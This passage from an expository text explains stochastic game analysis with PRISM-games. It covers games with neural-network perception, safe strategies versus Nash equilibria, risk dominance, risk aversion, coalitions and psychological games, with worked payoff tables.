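Another approach is to give only one player incomplete information. If neither player sees everything, each has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. A fully informed player avoids this because it knows what the other has observed and can work out the other's belief. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, study two-player games of this kind in which the players have opposite aims. The opponent is fully informed, so the guarantee for the partially informed player is cautious.

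The value of such a game is a function of the partially informed player's belief. In the jamming example, let b be the probability that A is jammed. With one slot left, sending on B succeeds with probability 0.8b and sending on A with probability 0.8(1 − b). The value is the larger of the two, which is 0.8 if the sender is certain and 0.4 at b = 1/2. Each plan's success probability is linear in b, and the value is the maximum over all plans, so it is a convex function of the belief.

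Yan and colleagues use this convex shape to bound the value from both sides. The plans found so far give a lower bound. For an upper bound, the program computes upper limits on the value at a few beliefs and joins them with straight lines, since a convex function never rises above a line between two of its points. In the example, joining the values at b = 0 and b = 1 gives an upper bound of 0.8 at b = 1/2. Computing the value at b = 1/2 lowers this bound to 0.4, which equals the lower bound.

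The algorithm, a form of heuristic search value iteration, repeatedly picks beliefs where the gap between the bounds is large and likely to matter. Yan and colleagues prove that the gap at the initial belief eventually falls below any chosen ε. The result therefore has a proven error bound, unlike the estimates that PRISM-games computes for CSGs without a step limit. The proof relies on discounted rewards and assumes that the game has a value, which some games with a continuous range of states do not have.

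### Perception through a neural network

Yan and colleagues developed the method for players who perceive a continuous environment through a neural network, which assigns each situation to one of finitely many classes. The player sees only the class. For the type of network they use, the situations divide into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and the network's output is constant within each region. The program can therefore compute with regions instead of individual points.

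In one example, a car approaches a pedestrian who may cross the road. A network trained on video data uses two successive positions of the pedestrian to classify crossing as unlikely, likely or very likely. The car sees this classification and chooses how to accelerate or brake, with a penalty for a collision. The pedestrian is the fully informed opponent, so the analysis covers the worst possible pedestrian behaviour for the car, including behaviour that exploits the network's mistakes.

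The other example is a pursuit game in which the pursuer uses a network to determine which cell of a 3 × 3 grid it is in. Yan and colleagues computed strategies for two networks of different accuracy. With the less accurate one, the pursuer repeatedly mistook its own position and moved the wrong way. The evader exploited these errors, and the pursuer did considerably worse.

The implementation is a prototype separate from PRISM-games. It represents a belief by a finite set of weighted sample positions and may need many of them to approximate the belief well. A follow-up paper, *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024), computes strategies for the same model during play instead of in advance.

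## Should a rational player act on the verified numbers?

Suppose a model of the stag hunt is accurate and the program has solved it correctly. The guarantee query returns 2 for player 1, and the equilibrium query returns 6. Whether player 1 should cooperate depends on whether these numbers represent guaranteed payoffs, predictions or advice.

A guaranteed value is what a player can obtain whatever the others do, so player 1 can count on 2 without any assumptions about the other hunters. The equilibrium value of 6 is a correct prediction only if both sides play the equilibrium that the program selected. Player 1 should cooperate only if the coalition is likely enough to cooperate too, because player 1 gets 0 by cooperating alone.

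If one designer programs both sides, such as two robots in the same warehouse, they can install both strategies and know what will happen. A designer who programs only one robot has to consider what the other robot will do.

### One value, two strategies

An equilibrium strategy can be risky even when the equilibrium pays no more than a player can guarantee. Consider this game:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
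|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Player 1 plays bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both players toss a coin and each gets 3 on average. Each can also guarantee 3. PRISM-games would therefore return 3 for player 1 in both types of query, but with different strategies. To guarantee 3, player 1 has to play top with probability 3/4. The table shows player 1's expected payoff for different strategies of player 2:

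| Probability that player 2 plays left | Top | Bottom | Coin toss (equilibrium) | Top with probability 3/4 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The coin toss secures only 2 because it is chosen to make player 2 indifferent between left and right, which depends on player 2's payoffs, not player 1's. In a zero-sum game, making player 2 indifferent would also protect player 1, whose payoff would then be the same against left and right.

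In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi called games like this "unprofitable" and argued that rational players should use their safe strategies. Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed such a game in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972). According to Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), they did not know what to recommend but found the safe strategies preferable. In 1985, Aumann wrote more firmly that it was "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

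The argument for the equilibrium is that the safe strategies are not best responses to each other. If player 1 expects player 2 to play safe, by choosing left with probability 1/4, then player 1 can expect 3.5 from top instead of 3. But if player 2 foresees this and plays left, player 2 gets 6 and player 1 gets only 2. Harsanyi himself later favored the equilibrium. The general theory he published with Reinhard Selten in 1988 recommends only strategies that no player has a reason to abandon, and in this game only the coin toss qualifies.

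As the table shows, if player 1 has a definite belief about what player 2 will do, player 1 should often use neither strategy. For example, if player 1 thinks player 2 will play left with probability 3/4, playing bottom gives an expected payoff of 4.5. The safe strategy suits a player who has no idea what the other will do.

In experiments, neither equilibrium nor safe play predicted people's choices well. Morgan and Sefton (2002) tested two such games in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, and neither strategy accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game. In the two-action game of *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, subjects chose their own probabilities, which differed greatly from both strategies. A model in which players make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more, predicted their average choices well.

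### Advice for one player and advice for everyone

*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) sets out Nash's argument that a theory of rational play must recommend an equilibrium. Suppose the theory recommends one strategy to each player and everybody knows the theory. If the recommendations were not an equilibrium, some player would gain by deviating, so players who understood the theory would not follow it.

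This argument applies when all players receive the advice and expect each other to follow it. It does not cover advice given to only one player, because the other players may never have heard of the recommended equilibrium.

Even players who use the same program can fail to coordinate. In the earlier timetable example, agreement gives the two users payoffs of (3, 1), (2, 2) or (1, 3), and PRISM-games selects the outcome that is best for the side listed first in the query. If each user runs the query with their own name first, each will choose their own favourite timetable and both will get nothing. Either user could have guaranteed an expected payoff of 6/11, about 0.55, by randomising among the three timetables with suitable probabilities.

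Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that safe strategies don't have this problem. If a player has several, any one of them secures the guaranteed value, whatever the other player chooses. A player also needs to know only their own payoffs to find a safe strategy, so the guarantee still holds if the opponent's payoffs are wrong in the model, but the equilibrium may not.

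### What the players must know

Rationality alone is not enough to produce an equilibrium. Suppose both players are rational, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on. Each plays a best response to some belief about the other and expects the other to do the same. To find the actions they might play, we delete every action that is not a best response to any belief, then repeat this with the actions that are left. Game theorists call the actions that remain at the end rationalizable.

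In the stag hunt, this eliminates only half cooperation, because either full cooperation or none is always better for the coalition. Player 1 may therefore cooperate, expecting the coalition to cooperate, while the coalition stays out, expecting player 1 to stay out too. Player 1 then gets 0, even though both sides are rational.

Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that if each of two players knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects, then their expectations form a Nash equilibrium.

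In the top-or-bottom game, for example, suppose player 1 expects player 2 to choose left with probability 0.6. Bottom then has an expected payoff of 3.6 and top 2.8, so player 1 will choose bottom. Player 2 knows player 1's expectation and that player 1 is rational, so player 2 expects bottom and will choose right. But player 1 knows this too, so player 1 can't expect left with probability 0.6. The same kind of contradiction rules out every expectation except 1/2 for each player.

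With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are stricter. The players must start with the same beliefs and differ only because of what each has learned. What they expect each other to do must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The theorem is about what each player expects the other to do. In the top-or-bottom game, each player may choose an action without tossing a coin, as long as the other considers both actions equally likely. The probabilities in a verified profile can therefore describe what each player should expect the other to do, and need not be instructions to randomise.

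Such an equilibrium is fragile, because bottom becomes strictly better than top if player 1 thinks left has a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.5. In the stag hunt, by contrast, if either all or none of the coalition's members cooperate, cooperating remains player 1's best choice as long as the probability that they all cooperate is above 1/3.

A verified profile can help create the expectations it depends on if both sides see it and trust each other to follow it. The model checker doesn't test whether either condition holds. Parker lists reasoning about players' knowledge as a possible addition to the logics and algorithms for stochastic games.

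### Choosing an equilibrium by payoff or by risk

When a game has several equilibria, players also have to expect the same one. Harsanyi and Selten used two criteria to choose between equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. Risk dominance compares how confident the players must be in each other to play each equilibrium.

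In the stag hunt, half cooperation is never a best response, so we can leave it out. Player 1 gains by cooperating if the coalition cooperates with probability above 1/3, since 6 × 1/3 = 2. The coalition gains by cooperating if player 1 does so with probability above 4/9, since 9 × 4/9 = 4. In general, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of cooperation by the other side at which players 1 and 2 are indifferent. Cooperation risk-dominates staying out if

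p₁ + p₂ < 1.

Here the sum is 1/3 + 4/9 = 7/9, so both criteria favour cooperation. They disagree in a two-player version that van Damme analyses:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 stays out | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating is now worthwhile for each player only if they think the other will cooperate with probability at least 2/3. These two probabilities add up to 4/3, which is more than 1, so staying out risk-dominates cooperation, although cooperation would give both players more. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoffs in such cases and selected (4, 4). Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing.

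PRISM-games also selects (4, 4), because it chooses the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs. This rule differs from payoff dominance too, since it would select an equilibrium with payoffs (10, 1) over one with (5, 5), although player 2 would be much worse off.

Talking beforehand may not help the players. Aumann argued in 1990 that communication can't create trust where there was none. In van Damme's version, a player who plans to stay out gets 3 if the other cooperates and 2 otherwise. Such a player would also promise to cooperate, so the promise is no evidence of what a player will do. The argument is weaker for the three hunters, because a side that stays out gets the same payoff whatever the other side does and so gains nothing from a false promise.

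Slight uncertainty about the payoffs can also make players choose the less risky equilibrium. In a 1993 paper, Hans Carlsson and van Damme let the payoff for staying out vary. If both players stay out, each gets x, and a player who stays out alone gets x + 1. The table above has x = 2. Each player observes x with a small error.

A player who observes a value well above 3 stays out, because that is better whatever the other does. A player who observes a value just below 3 thinks there is about an even chance that the other has observed a higher value and will stay out. If the other cooperates with probability q, staying out is worth x + q and cooperating is worth 4q. Since q is at most about 1/2, staying out is better by at least about x − 1.5, so this player stays out too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower values, and so on down to x = 1.5. Below 1.5, a similar argument starting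 from negative values of x leads both players to cooperate. At x = 2, both players therefore stay out, even though both are almost certain that they would each get 4 if both cooperated.

### The cost of assuming hostility

A player who chooses a guaranteed payoff may give up a larger expected one. In the stag hunt, if player 1 believes that the coalition will cooperate fully with probability 0.8 and otherwise not at all, player 1 expects 4.8 from cooperating, while staying out secures 2. The robots on the grid could also both arrive with certainty in equilibrium, but neither could guarantee this alone.

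A guarantee can even drop sharply because of an action the opponent has little reason to use. Ismail illustrates this by adding one action to an unprofitable game. Suppose either player in the top-or-bottom game can also withdraw. A player who withdraws gets 0, and a player who stays in while the other withdraws loses 0.1. Player 1's guaranteed value drops from 3 to 0, because staying in with any probability now risks a small loss. But the coin-toss equilibrium remains, since a player who switched to withdrawing would get 0 instead of 3.

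Ismail proposes a compromise between caution and trust. Each player values a possible agreement by the worst result that could follow if the other side either keeps it or makes a change that benefits itself. In the stag hunt, the coalition can't gain by abandoning full cooperation, so player 1 values that agreement at 6. If the agreement were for player 1 to cooperate while the coalition stayed out, player 1 would value it at 0. rPATL has no formula for this kind of guarantee.

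To make some gains, a player must trust the other to do more than follow self-interest. Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, writes that players need restraint and cooperation to do better than their safe strategies. In the top-or-bottom game, suppose that player 2 always plays left and player 1 plays top with probability 0.6. Each then gets 3.6 on average, which is more than either can guarantee. But player 1 could get 6 by always playing bottom, which would leave player 2 with nothing.

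Caution doesn't always cost anything, however. The guaranteed value is only the worst case, and two cautious players may both do better than in equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give this example, in which players can't randomise:

| | Player 2 plays x | Player 2 plays y | Player 2 plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays x | 1, 1 | 2, 9 | 7, 8 |
| Player 1 plays y | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
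| Player 1 plays z | 8, 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 6 |

The only equilibrium is for both to play y, which gives each 5. The safe action is z, because its lowest payoff is 4, compared with 1 for x and 3 for y. If both players play z, each gets 6. If one expects the other to play z and plays x instead, that player gets 7 and the other gets 8.

When players can randomise, cautious play can still give both of them more than every equilibrium does, if one has at least two actions and the other at least three. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that this is impossible when both have only two, and that the advantage typically persists under small changes in the payoffs.

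### When the spread of results matters

Guarantees and equilibria use expected rewards, so a certain 3 and an even chance of 0 or 6 count as equally good. Many people would prefer the certain 3. A guaranteed value of 3 is also an expectation, so the player may get less than 3. If player 1 uses the safe strategy in the top-or-bottom game and player 2 plays right, player 1 gets 4 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4. A player who must avoid getting 0 should always play top, which gives at least 2.

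In game theory, payoffs are normally utilities, which already reflect a player's attitude to risk. A player whose utilities are 0, 3 and 6 is indifferent between the certain 3 and the gamble. But the rewards in a PRISM-games model often represent money, energy or messages, so the analyst has to convert them into utilities or assume that the player cares only about the average.

Suppose that player 1's utility is the square root of the reward. An even chance of 0 or 6 then has an expected utility of √6/2, or about 1.22, the same as a certain reward of 1.5. In the top-or-bottom game, player 1's safe strategy is now to play top with probability 0.81 instead of 0.75. In equilibrium, player 1 still plays top and bottom with equal probability, because player 1's equilibrium strategy depends only on player 2's payoffs. Player 2 now plays left with probability 0.66 instead of 0.5.

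In a game with several steps, the analyst has to take the square root of the total reward rather than of each reward, because the square root of a total is not the sum of the square roots. Suppose a player faces the gamble between 0 and 6 twice. The total is 0, 6 or 12, and its expected utility is about 2.09, equivalent to a certain total of 4.4. Converting each reward separately would make the two gambles look equivalent to a total of only 3. The analyst therefore has to record the running total in the model's state and assign its utility as the reward at the end, which can greatly increase the number of states.

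When the state records the total reward, the analyst can also query the probability of reaching a given total. In the top-or-bottom game, player 1 can guarantee a reward of at least 2 with probability 1, but at least 3 with probability only 1/2.

Risk aversion also makes players' behaviour harder for an observer to predict. An observer who infers players' beliefs from the bets they accept can't separate how likely they think an outcome is from how much they would value extra money if it happened. According to *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, the set of possible equilibria is typically larger than the set of correlated equilibria when players are risk averse.

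### Coalitions that fall apart

A coalition's guaranteed value holds only if its members stay together. Suppose three users share 3 units of bandwidth, and any two of them can vote to divide all of it between themselves. A query about any pair returns 3. Each answer is correct, but no division of the bandwidth is stable. If users 1 and 2 take 1.5 each, user 3 can offer user 2 a share of 2 and keep 1. User 1 can then make user 3 a better offer, and so on.

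To see that this holds for every division, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the users' shares. No pair can gain by breaking away only if

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 3 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3.

Adding these inequalities and dividing by 2 shows that the users would need at least 4.5 units in total, but there are only 3.

The equilibrium queries are also limited because they consider only deviations by one side at a time. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can benefit all its members by deviating together. The three-player prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because in its only Nash equilibrium everybody defects and gets 1, but all three would get 7 if they switched to cooperation together. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention earlier work that defined strong equilibria for a restricted class of CSGs and gave an approximate method for checking whether one exists.

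### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

So far, a player's payoff has depended only on what happens, but people may also care about what they or others expected to happen. For example, a rejection hurts more if we were confident of success. The psychological games mentioned earlier allow for this, and *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) adds them to a prototype of PRISM-games.

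In a psychological equilibrium, everyone's beliefs match the strategies the players actually use, and no player can gain by deviating while those beliefs stay fixed.

In one example, player 1 submits a proposal, which goes to player 2 or player 3 with equal probability. Player 3 always prefers to reject it. Player 2 gets 1 for rejecting it and 6c for accepting it, where c is the probability of acceptance that player 2 thinks player 1 expects. Let p be the probability that player 2 accepts. In equilibrium, beliefs are correct, so c = p/2 and accepting is worth 3p. There are three equilibria:

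| Probability that player 2 accepts | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Player 3's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | −8/9 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | −1 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

The proposal has the best chance in the last row, but player 1 is worst off there. Player 1's confidence in that row leads to severe disappointment if the proposal goes to player 3.

Beliefs can also change which offers people accept. In a version of the ultimatum game, player 1 proposes a fair or a greedy division of 10 units. A fair proposal gives each player 5. A greedy proposal gives 9 to player 1 and 1 to player 2 if player 2 accepts it, and nothing to either if player 2 rejects it. If the players care only about these amounts, the program selects the greedy proposal and player 2 accepts it.

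The psychological version adds a reward, multiplied by each player's sensitivity θ, for returning kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. We can calculate from Kwiatkowska and colleagues' payoffs that player 2 prefers to reject a greedy proposal once θ₂ exceeds 1/18. If θ₁ is at least 2/9, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 makes a fair proposal and player 2 accepts it, so a small concern for fairness can change the prediction based on the amounts alone.

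In another example, a pedestrian may cross in front of a car that has the right of way. Crossing carries a psychological penalty of μ times the probability that the pedestrian is expected to cross. With μ = 2, in one equilibrium the pedestrian crosses with probability 1/2 and the car slows down with probability 3/4, so a dangerous encounter is possible. With μ = 5, the only equilibrium is for the pedestrian to wait and the car to keep its speed. The payoffs imply that the change happens at μ = 4.

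Psychological games are harder to solve than ordinary ones. For example, if only one player has a choice and doesn't care about the result, an ordinary game always has an equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs in which that player picks a single action. In a psychological game, reaching the largest sum may require the player to randomise, and in one example they have to choose an action with probability 0.45. The program solves a nonlinear optimisation problem for each support, and took about a minute on a repeated pedestrian game with 506 states.

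The method for games with several steps also lets payoffs depend on beliefs about the current step but not earlier ones, because backward induction doesn't generally work when a player's payoff depends on what they believed about earlier moves. Kwiatkowska and colleagues partly avoid this restriction in the repeated pedestrian game by including in the state a count of how often the car has slowed down and the pedestrian has waited. When the players noticed each other's past decisions more reliably, the pedestrian crossed less often on average.
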